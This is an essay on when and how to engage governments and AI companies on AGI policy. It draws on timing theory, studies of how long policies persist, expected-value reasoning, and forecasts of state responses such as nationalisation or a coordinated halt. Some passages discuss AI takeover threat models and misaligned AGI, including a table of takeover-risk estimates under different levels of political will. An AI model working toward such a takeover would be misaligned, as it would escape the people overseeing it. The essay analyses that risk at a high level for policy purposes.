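# Engaging governments and AI companies before AGI is near: how to prepare, what to expect and what to ask for

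## What early engagement is and where governments stand now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. As of December 2026, many people at the leading AI companies think it is close. Some governments have begun to act, but most have not. Early engagement means explaining the technology to people with authority over it, and asking them for particular things, before an accident or a breakthrough leaves them little choice. Researchers, campaigners, company staff and civil servants do this policy work. Their requests range from a briefing or a research budget to a law or a treaty. Some take far longer to carry out than others, so what counts as early depends on the request.

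Published definitions of AGI largely agree but differ on the range of tasks a system must handle. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (US National Science and Technology Council, 2016) requires human performance across the full range of cognitive tasks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) requires only a wide variety of tasks. A system that writes software better than most engineers but cannot run a project for a month might meet the second definition but not the first, so two officials could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

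The difficulty is worse for lawyers. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) argued that a legal definition has to let a court decide precisely and easily whether a given system falls under it. He doubted that any definition of general intelligence could do that, and suggested that lawmakers name specific abilities that could lead to AGI, such as a system's ability to repeatedly improve its own performance. The loose definition is good enough for planning, but a plan that depends on some authority declaring that AGI has arrived is probably a bad one.

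### Who can act, and how quickly

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from about 2023, lists the actors who could shape advanced AI, and the list runs from chip suppliers to the news media. Seven kinds matter most for early engagement:

- Legislatures pass binding laws and budgets.
- Executives, meaning presidents, prime ministers and their ministries, issue orders, write strategies and negotiate with other states.
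- Regulators apply the law they already have. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, told Google's parent company that a self-driving car could itself count as the driver, as Brundage and Bryson (2016), in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, recount.
- Security agencies have money as well as secrets. Much of the US government's AI research funding at that time came from defence and intelligence bodies.
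- Standards bodies such as the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, write technical specifications that companies and lawmakers can adopt.
- International bodies such as the OECD produce shared principles and sometimes treaties.
- AI companies decide what to train and what to release, and their internal policies can work as a kind of private regulation.

These actors move at very different speeds. A company's leadership can postpone a release in a single meeting. The White House announced a series of AI workshops in May 2016 and had finished a report by October. In Europe, by contrast, a Commission expert group published ethics guidelines for AI in 2019, and the Commission published a white paper in 2020 and proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Commission's power to fine the makers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, about five years after the proposal (*The EU can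 now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, The Next Web, August 2026).

A scenario in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) shows why this matters. A leading laboratory realises that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman abilities in strategically important fields within 6 to 24 months. If it told the government that same day, a measure that takes five weeks to build would be ready months before the laboratory reached those abilities, but a law that takes five years would arrive three to four and a half years after.

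If a measure takes *L* years to put in place, the chance that it comes too late is the chance that AGI arrives within *L* years of the start. Dafoe cited a survey of AI researchers whose median answers gave roughly a 10% chance of AI better than all humans at all tasks within ten years, and 25% within twenty. By those estimates, a treaty effort that began in 2018 had about a 10% chance of finishing too late if it needed ten years, and 25% if it needed twenty. Dafoe warned that such forecasts are not especially reliable, and anyone who now thinks AGI is close has to put both figures much higher. There can therefore be enough time to set up a company's release committee but too little to negotiate a treaty.

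Whether AGI is "near" depends on lead times. A government is in the "early" phase while experts still dispute the evidence, few officials care and most policy options remain open. Different governments can be in different phases at the same time, and so can different measures within one government.

### Two ideas about timing

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People could control a technology while it is young, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

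In July 1908, for example, a member of the House of Lords urged Parliament to deal very strenuously with dust, the great nuisance of motoring. According to Hansard (1908), he cited a Royal Commission that had found the dust harmful to people who used the roads or lived beside them, and that had proposed remedies, beginning with changes to the structure of the car. The complaint was fair, but it gave little indication of how cars would affect city air, road deaths and the layout of towns over the following century. By the time those effects were clear, people had built suburbs and industries around the car, and changing course meant rebuilding them.

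For AI, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. Even a legislature that learned of a harm on the first day would need years to respond, and many of generative AI's risks became apparent only after companies had put the systems into wide use.

Collingridge responded to the dilemma mostly by proposing ways to make decisions easier to correct, such as keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and choosing designs that still perform tolerably when someone has made a mistake. He also thought that people could avoid big mistakes by learning from similar decisions, even before they knew much about the technology at hand. Genus and Stirling complain that later authors quote the dilemma and neglect these remedies. Writers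 often cite it as a case for early control or for waiting, though Collingridge drew neither conclusion. Applied to AI policy, his remedies favour a rule with a review date, and an agency whose staff know enough to revise it, over a detailed scheme that nobody can easily undo.

Collingridge's argument may apply less strongly to AI than to some other new technologies. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), which discusses the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's work on global AI governance, points out that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover, unlike space travel and the early internet. It adds that some early attempts to regulate cyberspace overreached. If courts and regulators can already handle most uses of AI, governments lose less by waiting. That seems right for AI in a hospital or a lorry, but it is less reassuring for AGI, because a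 system that can do nearly all cognitive work would not fall within any one regulator's field.

Collingridge's dilemma concerns when steering would work, but it doesn't explain when a government will be willing to steer. The standard account of that is the multiple streams model, which the American political scientist John Kingdon built from interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington and published in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three streams: problems that compete for officials' attention, proposals that specialists work over for years, and politics, which includes elections, public moods and changes of personnel. The streams run largely independently, but occasionally a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. This opens a policy window, a short period in which large changes can pass.

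Suppose a town has a dangerous road junction. Parents have complained about it for years, and the town engineer has had plans for a pedestrian crossing for almost as long. Then a car hits a child there a month before the council election, and within two weeks the council votes to fund a fix. It chooses the crossing because the plans already exist. Without them, it might have put up a warning sign and moved on.

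Steering is easiest early on, but opportunities to pass major policies tend to come only once a problem has become hard to ignore, which is often late. Early advocates usually cannot get a large measure passed, so their useful work is mostly preparing proposals for later. The value of that work depends on whether an opportunity comes and whether the proposals still fit the circumstances when it does.

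### How the early phase began

In 2016 the White House held public workshops on AI, asked for written comments in June and received 161. In October the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, published its report. The council gave AGI about a page and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "should have little impact on current policy".

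The council gave two reasons. First, it accepted what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that AGI was at least decades away, and the covering letter called human-level AI within 20 years very unlikely. Second, it held that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, it thought government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and fund some research on longer-term ones.

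The council's own evidence weakened its argument from timing. Its report also cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, four years after the letter's 20-year period would end. In a footnote, it put expert estimates anywhere from 2030 to centuries away. The claim that good policy would look the same either way was stronger. It holds up well for safety research and hiring technical staff, but it fails for measures like a treaty on superintelligence, which take many years to put in place and which nobody would pursue for the AI of 2016 alone.

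The council also reported milestones that researchers had suggested as signs that AGI might be approaching. One was a single system that could handle a wide range of loosely structured tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Another was a single method that could do work that had previously needed several. A third was progress on transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned in one field to new ones. Within a few years, large language models made a lot of progress towards the last two. An interagency subcommittee was responsible for monitoring such milestones, but monitoring is of limited use when it doesn't lead to decisions.

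MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) collects a sample of the written comments, which give a good picture of an early phase. The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI as hypothetical and based on a misunderstanding. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, asked officials to avoid alarming language while nobody could quantify the risk. AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it also wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering and raised the idea of limiting how fast automated systems may make decisions. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for research on making AI systems learn what their users want. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford offered four research topics that were ready to start.

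In that sample, the people most worried about AGI mainly wanted research, which the council also recommended. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AGI risk, called the outcome "very promising", although the council had just advised that the danger of superintelligence should not be the main driver of policy. Expectations were low. President Obama told *Wired* that later generations would be able to see general AI coming and work out what to do. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, thought it "much too early to think about regulation". Brundage and Bryson disagreed, arguing that policy can matter most in a technology's early stages and that governments were already making AI policy, whether or not they called it that, through research grants, patent law and rules for driverless cars.

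Two years later, in May 2018, Everitt and colleagues reviewed the field and wrote that one could say "public policy on AGI does not exist". Governments' AI policies consisted mostly of funding for research and industry and preliminary work on ethics and law, and they rarely covered AGI as a separate subject. The EU and its industry partners had committed more than 3 billion euros to AI and robotics, South Korea and Japan had started large investment programmes, and China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In Washington, the 2016 consultation had come to very little because an election had changed what Kingdon calls the politics stream, and the Trump administration dropped the effort and concentrated on military AI and cybersecurity.

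There were also few proposals. In August 2018 Dafoe wrote that leaders of governments and firms were asking for policy guidance while scholarly attention to the subject "remains negligible". At least some officials would have listened, but the specialists had not yet worked out what to tell them. This differs from the usual picture of advocates who have finished plans but cannot get a hearing.

In September 2021 the British government went considerably further than the American position of 2016. Its *National AI Strategy* said the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, meaning the risk of a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, and gave a particular office work to do on the problem. The strategy's two actions were modest, and neither put an obligation on any company. The Office for AI was to coordinate work across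 departments on assessing long-term risks, which included checking how much technical expertise the government had. Officials were also to work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophes.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

Several governments now have binding rules on AI. The EU has had powers to enforce its AI Act on general-purpose models since August. In the United States, the binding rules on the most advanced models come from the states. California's transparency law has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). These laws require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't require a licence for the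 models. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services date from 2023, and South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, but neither is mainly about AGI.

At federal level, the United States relies on companies' promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Britain has built expertise since its 2021 strategy, and its AI Security Institute now tests frontier models itself. This gives ministers a source of evidence that hardly any government had in 2016, although testing models is not the same as regulating them.

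Much international AI policy is even less binding. *Advanced AI Governance* lists three nonbinding texts, the OECD's AI principles (2019), UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics (2021) and the G7's guidelines (2023), along with a Council of Europe convention that was then a draft and only potentially binding. Most of the world's governments have probably done little more about advanced AI than support texts like these. Many are roughly where the US government was ten years ago, but they have much less time.

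Whether engagement is early depends on the government and the request. The European Commission already has the power to inspect AI models, so it is too late to propose it there. The same proposal would be early in a country where no official yet works on advanced AI. California already requires large developers to publish safety plans, but its law leaves open whether they should need a licence to train a model.

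## Deciding whether to engage now or wait

People who want to engage governments early usually argue that institutions take years to build, that early choices last, and that hardly anyone else is doing the work. Even if they are right, the work can do harm, because a lasting policy may be a bad one. Whether to engage now or wait depends on how well these claims hold for AI and how likely an early success is to make things worse.

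### Work that cannot wait

The usual reason for waiting is that the evidence improves during the years it takes to build a law like the EU's AI Act. But Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the case for a strong intervention can weaken as the evidence improves, a variant of Collingridge's dilemma. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing a border can keep the disease out in the first weeks, when officials know little about it. By the time officials know a great deal, the disease is already inside and closing the border achieves much less. Kolt and colleagues expect something similar where many businesses depend on one AI system, such as a flawed automated trading tool.

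That is a reason to start some things early, but not everything. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord sorted work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin on a similar scale) by when it is best done. One effect, which he called nearsightedness, favours working late, because people see a danger more clearly as it gets closer and so waste less effort on problems that never arise.

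Other effects favour working early. A field or an institution is easier to steer before it has gathered momentum, and Ord called this early steering course setting. People who improve their skills early have longer to use them, and those who recruit early gain more years of work from their recruits. Some problems also have steps that must be done in order, so ten people cannot do in one year what one person could do in ten. In 2014, Ord concluded that the next decade should go more to course setting, self-improvement and growth, and that the focus on detailed research into particular risks should come in the decades after that. By his timetable, the first period is over.

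In AI policy, deciding which agency will be responsible for frontier models is course setting, hiring engineers into that agency is growth, and writing the exact test a model must pass is detailed work. A test written in 2016, when housecleaning robots were a suggested milestone, would probably have measured the wrong things.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at the same Oxford institute, had a different emphasis in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He argued that, all else being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might arrive early. Only the people already at work can help if AGI comes soon, whereas a larger workforce will have had years to prepare if it comes late.

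Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives soon, after 1,000 person-years of preparation, and an 80% chance that it arrives much later, after 20,000. Suppose also that each doubling of the total effort lowers the risk by the same amount. The value of one more person-year is then proportional to the scenario's probability divided by the total effort it will receive. That gives 0.2/1,000 for early arrival and 0.8/20,000 for late arrival, so an extra year is worth five times as much if spent on the less likely scenario. These numbers are invented, but Cotton-Barratt made the same point about AI, that people may be putting too little into scenarios where it comes soon, because those scenarios look unlikely and nobody will have time to address them later.

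For this year's work, Ord's list favours training and institution-building, which produce results slowly, while Cotton-Barratt's argument favours whatever would help if AGI came soon. In 2014 a training programme for young officials could serve both purposes. If AGI is forecast to be a few years off, a programme whose graduates reach senior posts in 2036 helps only if AGI arrives later than that, whereas hiring people who already have the skills helps either way.

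### Whether early policies last

An early win is worth little if the next government repeals it, or if the same law would have passed two years later anyway. People who estimate the value of policy campaigns have typically assumed that a win adds about five years of the policy. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tested that assumption on more than 800 US state policies that voters had narrowly passed or narrowly rejected in referendums since 1900. He checked whether each was in force decades later.

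Simply comparing passed policies with rejected ones would mislead, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive. Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which avoids the problem by looking only at cases close to a threshold. He took votes within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass, usually 50%. A measure that wins 50.2% of the vote has almost the same support as one that wins 49.8%, and bad weather on polling day could have swapped them, but only one becomes law. If the narrow winners are much more likely to be in force 40 years later, passing must be the main reason. In symbols, the effect after *t* years is

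*E*(*t*) = P(in force after *t* years | barely passed) − P(in force after *t* years | barely rejected)

Freitas-Groff found that passing raised the chance that a policy was in force by more than 40 percentage points, whether he looked 20, 40 or 100 years later. After a century, just under 80% of the barely passed policies were in force, against just under 40% of the barely rejected ones. Many rejected measures eventually passed, mostly in the first few years and decades, and after that the gap changed slowly. He estimated the half-life of the effect at about 50 years and thought that passing probably kept a policy in force for at least 100 extra years on average. The pattern was similar across topics and political leanings, for policies with large and small effects on state budgets, and in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums.

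These figures describe the effect of getting an existing proposal passed. A campaign that nobody else would have run should have a larger effect, which Freitas-Groff estimated at around 60%. That estimate relies on the strong assumption that passing a measure has the same effect on the first attempt as on any later one.

The explanation that best fitted his data was that interest in a policy peaks around the vote and then fades. He found no evidence that voters change their minds in response to a policy, or that policies build their own support.

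If that is why policies last, AI policies may not last as long. Freitas-Groff found somewhat less persistence when a policy was likely to attract more interest after the vote, and interest in AI is growing. Kolt and colleagues note that the US executive order on AI of October 2023 lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it. One order proves little, since a president can revoke an order alone, and Freitas-Groff cites research in which executive orders were repealed even less often than the policies he studied. But this order was one of the best-known AI policies in the country, and an obscure reporting rule would probably have had a better chance of lasting.

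His results also offer tentative evidence that policies persist less when officials can adjust their strength. Bills that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form, and taxes follow a similar pattern, so winning the first vote makes less difference. Officials can adjust most AI rules in this way, for example by changing the size of a fine or the amount of computing power at which a duty begins.

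The hundred-year figures matter less for AI than they might seem to. If AGI arrives within ten years, it could make most of today's AI law obsolete, a limit Freitas-Groff raises himself. An advocate mainly needs to know whether a policy passed now will be in force during those few years, and whether one that fails will get another chance in time. The day after a vote, every passed measure is law and no rejected one is, so the gap between the two groups starts at 100 points. It shrinks only as rejected measures later pass.

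Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, measured how quickly that happens by applying the same design to 1,640 referendums on preserving open land that American municipalities held between 1988 and 2012. Towns that narrowly rejected a measure held about 0.47 more referendums over the next five years than towns that narrowly approved one, and second attempts passed about half the time. More than a quarter of the towns that rejected a measure eventually approved one. But on average, conservation funding in the towns that had initially rejected a measure never caught up with funding in the other towns.

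A narrow defeat is not final, so an advocate need not treat each bill as the last chance. But most of the towns where a measure lost still had no such policy five years later, and advocates of AI policy may not have longer than that. An AI bill is also harder to retry than a vote on buying farmland, because both the technology and the opposition change between attempts. Both studies concern measures that had already reached a ballot and came close to passing. Many proposals about AGI are nowhere near that stage, and Freitas-Groff concedes that it is tricky to say what his results imply for a campaign that must first make an obscure idea popular.

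### How few people are at work

Charbel Raphael Segerie argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that the field has too few advocates. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risks, and acknowledges that he has a stake in the answer. He estimates that roughly 500 people work on AI safety governance, in about 45 non-technical organisations. In the United States, he counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

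Segerie's evidence on how rarely anyone raises the subject is weaker. He searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and found the word "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader then used a language model to check the same submissions for the ideas rather than the words, and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or a similar concern. Segerie accepted that his keyword had been too narrow but maintained that under 1% discussed extinction or comparable outcomes.

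This scarcity may not last. By his figures, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, and the number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. By Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, each extra advocate adds less as others join. Still, when advocates stay away, officials hear from other groups. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics, according to figures Segerie takes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. If advocates wait, governments will probably still make AI policy, but with less of the advocates' input.

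### How an early success could do harm

If good policies last, bad ones will too, and it can be hard to tell in advance which are which. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) that for many goals he could not tell whether reaching them would do good or harm in the long run. He called this sign uncertainty. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, but it might also give an advantage to developers in countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might grow economies and so make politics less of a fight over how to divide wealth, but it might also leave too little time to make the systems safe.

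A footnote shows what this does to the value of a grant. Take $1 million with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now take a grant with the same 40% chance of success, a 40% chance of achieving nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

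0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. The second grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but it is worth half as much. Muehlhauser wrote that this was often enough for Open Philanthropy not to prioritise a goal.

Acting early can do serious harm if it locks in the wrong idea of the problem. Suppose a legislature defined dangerous AI by the size of the training run, and developers then learned to get the same abilities from much smaller runs. The most dangerous models might then fall outside the definition, but officials and companies would already have built their routines around it. According to Segerie, Dean Ball, an American policy writer who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but expects a bias towards action to produce bad lock-in. Ball also thinks the US government is incompetent and self-serving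 enough that light regulation is safer.

Segerie replies that the disagreement is mainly about how likely disaster is. If the chance of an AI takeover is about even, he argues, doing nothing is much riskier than lock-in. This answers someone who thinks regulation is too expensive, because harms such as paperwork or slower economic growth don't grow with the danger. But a higher chance of disaster makes a good law more valuable and also makes it more harmful to pass a bad law that keeps a good one out. The argument therefore doesn't answer someone who doubts that this government would write a law that helps.

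*On Pessimization*, an essay by Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is about movements that bring about the opposite of what they want. In Segerie's summary, raising awareness of AI risk backfires when advocates have no concrete proposals, because people put their energy into racing to build AI and founding new laboratories such as OpenAI. It is hard to explain why a technology is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful, and some listeners will remember only that it is powerful. Segerie partly agrees but thinks the remedy is for advocates to make clear requests, which they now do.

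The best-known precedent suggests that clear asks are not enough. In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, fearing that Germany would build an atomic bomb, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. They asked for a permanent link between the government and the physicists working on chain reactions, a supply of uranium ore, and money to speed up the experiments. Roosevelt set up a committee, which at first had about $6,000 to spend. The American effort grew large only after a British report in 1941 persuaded officials that a bomb was feasible, so the letter was one cause among several. German physicists never came close to building a bomb, and in July 1945 Szilard was collecting signatures on a petition urging President Truman not to use the American one on Japan without first offering terms of surrender.

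Szilard's warning went wrong because of what he asked for, not because officials misunderstood it. He thought a rival was ahead, so he asked for faster work on the technology, and in time he got it. A later nuclear warning shows how much the request matters. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, Ash Carter of Harvard and several colleagues wrote a report on what might happen to its nuclear weapons. They briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, whose staff were already working on a similar scheme. Nunn recalled that the senators built a consensus within three or four weeks. According to Open Philanthropy, the programme they created had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,616 warheads by 2013. Carter's warning was about as alarming as Szilard's, but the request was to help a former rival dismantle its weapons.

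The risk of starting a race also depends on how much governments already know. In 2016, a vivid briefing on AGI might have given a defence ministry the idea of building it. In December 2026, the American and Chinese governments hardly need advocates to tell them that AI is powerful, and most other governments could not join the race even if they wanted to. The remaining danger is closer to the one Szilard faced. An advocate could win a hearing by saying that a rival is ahead, and the government could respond by speeding up its programme instead of making it safer.

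Attention can also produce a backlash. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024. In his view, they called for extreme measures without having the evidence, which made a backlash inevitable and left the issue polarised and gridlocked. This is his impression, and such measures would have constrained his company. The 2024 election would also have changed US policy in any case. But people who worry about AGI have long had the same concern. Segerie recalls that when someone on the forum LessWrong proposed more outreach in 2022, the general verdict was that outreach backfires when people do it badly, and that they would do it badly. He thinks this was probably reasonable given the evidence at the time. MIRI, which mainly wanted research in 2016, has since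 turned its whole strategy towards communications.

### What political will might buy

Advocates accept these dangers because they think the gain could be very large. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to estimate it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted possible futures by how much political will there is to prevent a takeover by AI systems. In a comment, Charbel Raphael Segerie set out the chance of each future and the takeover risk within it:

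| Plan | What happens | Chance of this future | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international agreement; about ten years for safety work | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government secures one to three years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company does what it can | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost no dedicated effort | 15% | 75% |

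Multiplying each plan's probability by its risk and adding the results gives a total risk of about 38%, more than half of it from Plan D. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the total by 0.10 × (45 − 7) = 3.8 percentage points. Advocacy that achieved even a tenth of that would be very valuable.

Segerie's 2026 essay first used the fall from 45% to 7%, a relative cut of about 84%, to show how much political will could achieve. Greenblatt commented that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction, which would depend a lot on how well people carried out the plan and on how robust and focused the political will was. Segerie then changed his figures to about 45% for Plan D and 19% for Plan A, a cut of about 58%. With those figures, the same ten-point shift lowers the total by 2.6 points. The two sets are not strictly comparable, because Greenblatt's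 newer estimates use the definitions in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

A cut of more than half is still very large, but it is one forecaster's judgement, and it changed considerably in less than a year. It also describes how much safer the world would be if the political will existed. It doesn't show how much political will a year of meetings creates, or whether officials would use it to carry out a good plan.

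In the 2025 figures, going from Plan E to Plan D lowers the risk by 30 points and going from D to C lowers it by another 25, whereas going from C to A lowers it by 13. The first two steps depend mostly on what AI companies do, and Greenblatt recommended concentrating on Plans C and D. His estimates therefore support engaging company leaders and staff at least as strongly as they support working for a treaty.

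### What tips the choice

Muehlhauser's footnote compares two ways of acting now. To decide about timing, an advocate also needs a figure for waiting. Suppose someone spends two years studying the question before acting. The study halves the chance of harm, from 20% to 10%, but the delay lowers the chance of success from 40% to 30%. The expected value is

0.1 × (−100) + 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 20 units,

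exactly the same as acting now with a 20% chance of harm. The tie makes it easier to see what would change the decision. The table below also includes someone who waits without learning anything, and gives the expected values again with the harm twice as large and half as large.

| Option | Chance of harm | Chance of benefit | Harm of 100 | Harm of 200 | Harm of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, no risk of harm | 0% | 40% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
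| Act now, sign uncertain | 20% | 40% | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Wait and learn | 10% | 30% | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Wait without learning | 20% | 30% | 10 | −10 | 20 |

Waiting is better when it reduces the expected harm (its chance multiplied by its size) by more than it reduces the expected benefit. If a mistake would be hard to undo, the harm is larger, and waiting is worth 10 units while acting now is worth 0. If a law has a review date and an agency able to revise it, as Collingridge's remedies suggest, the harm is smaller, and acting now is worth 30 units while waiting is worth 25. An advocate can therefore sometimes improve the odds more by changing what they ask for than by changing when they ask.

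Waiting helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. The research that halves the risk of harm needs money and staff, and an advocate who does nothing while waiting loses part of the chance of success and gains nothing in return. Relying on a future crisis to persuade governments and companies has the same problem, because a crisis will do little good if nobody has prepared for it.

An advocate also has to fill in the table separately for each request. They might see little risk in helping a ministry hire people who understand the technology, but a lot in a licensing scheme that would decide who may build AGI. It makes sense to start helping with hiring now and study the licensing scheme for longer. Open Philanthropy did something similar in 2020. It paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing, for training and advice, and for bringing capable people into the field,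 but it backed advocacy only for goals it had come to think would help. Another middle course is for officials to gain information, staff and legal authority now so that they can act later.

The example assumes that waiting two years lowers the chance of success from 40% to 30%. Of its figures, this drop is the most likely to be wrong in December 2026. It might be fair if AGI were decades away. But if AGI is three years away and the measure takes two years to put in place, an advocate who first spends two years studying will finish a year too late, and the chance of success will be close to zero however much they learned.

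## Predicting what governments will do as AI advances

How long an advocate can study a question before acting depends partly on when governments will act anyway. Governments have responded to advanced AI often enough since 2023 to test some forecasts of their behavior fairly. Several did badly, often because forecasters assumed that governments would slowly come to recognize a single danger.

### What a usable forecast contains

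To be useful for planning, a forecast of how governments will respond to AGI needs to specify who will act, what will trigger the response, what the likely response is, how long after the trigger it will come, and what observation would show the forecast wrong. People often predict that governments will "wake up" to AGI, but this leaves out those details, and almost any event would seem to confirm it.

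In March 2026, for instance, an advocate could have written that if an AI company showed that its model could find and exploit serious software flaws by itself, the White House would ask within six months for early access to review such models, but would not require a licence. That forecast would have come true on 2 June, but it would have failed if six months had passed without a request or if the president had made the review compulsory.

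It also helps to estimate the trigger and the response separately. If *T* is the trigger and *R* the response,

P(*R*) = P(*T*) × P(*R* given *T*) + P(no *T*) × P(*R* given no *T*).

Suppose there is a 40% chance of a trigger this year, a 50% chance that the government acts if there is one, and a 5% chance that it acts if there isn't. The chance that it acts this year is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23%. If briefing officials raised the chance of action after a trigger from 50% to 60%, the overall chance would rise to 27%. These numbers are invented, but they show that most of the value of preparing officials depends on an event the advocate doesn't control.

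### Five forecasts and what they assume

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, describes four ways that states might respond to advanced AI: light-touch oversight, a US national project, threats of sabotage between rivals, and a coordinated halt. A fifth forecast, soft nationalisation, falls between the first two. Most of the forecasters didn't say what would prove their forecasts wrong, so the last column of the table suggests a test for each.

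| Forecast | Actor | Trigger | Response | Delay | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch oversight | US president and Congress | Nothing strong enough to outweigh growth | Contracts, help with security, voluntary rules | None | A law that lets officials block a release |
| Soft nationalisation | US security agencies | Each new ability with military uses | Security rules, then a say in company decisions | Years, in small steps | Several such abilities appear and companies still decide alone |
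| State-run project | US president | Fear of China, or theft of a model | The government directs the leading laboratories | By 2027 or 2028 | No such project by the end of 2028 |
| Threats of sabotage | US and China | A rival nears a decisive lead | Threats or attacks on its AI projects | Less time than the rival needs | A state gets far ahead and its rivals do nothing |
| Coordinated halt | US, China and others | Shared belief that the danger is too great | Monitoring, then a moratorium | Months at least | Leaders accept the danger and still hold no talks |

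Under light-touch oversight, company boards and chief executives stay in charge. The government buys their products and may help them guard against spies. The forecast assumes that security agencies are content to be customers, that voters keep electing leaders who put growth first, and that rivalry with China favours leaving companies alone. Barnett and Scher thought this likely in the short term and granted that it would alarm China less than a military project. They didn't think the arrangement could last, because no government would leave private companies in sole charge of systems that could help design new weapons. They want a halt and call every alternative reckless, which may make them too quick to judge it unstable, though people who want a race make the same argument about security.

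Soft nationalisation means gradual state control without a formal takeover. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, predicted in 2024 that the US government would control AI laboratories this way, choosing from a range of measures as the need arose. Their forecast assumes that security agencies will gain influence with each advance in AI, and that small steps will survive elections because both parties fear China. It is easy to mistake unrelated events for confirmation, since export controls on chips, a defence contract and a visit from the security services can all look like steps towards nationalisation. A fair test is whether officials now make decisions that companies used to make, such as when to release a model.

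Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a state-run project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence or keep it from foreign spies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) supports part of this reasoning. It cites a RAND study which found that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing their models, and notes that states were heavily involved in developing nuclear weapons, space travel and telecommunications. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

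Such a project would need security agencies strong enough to take over from the companies, and a fear of China that persists from one president to the next. It would also need money. Barnett and Scher estimate that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.5% of GDP a year at their peak, or roughly $150 billion a year in today's economy. Private companies already spend on that scale, so the government has less to offer them than it had for physicists in 1942.

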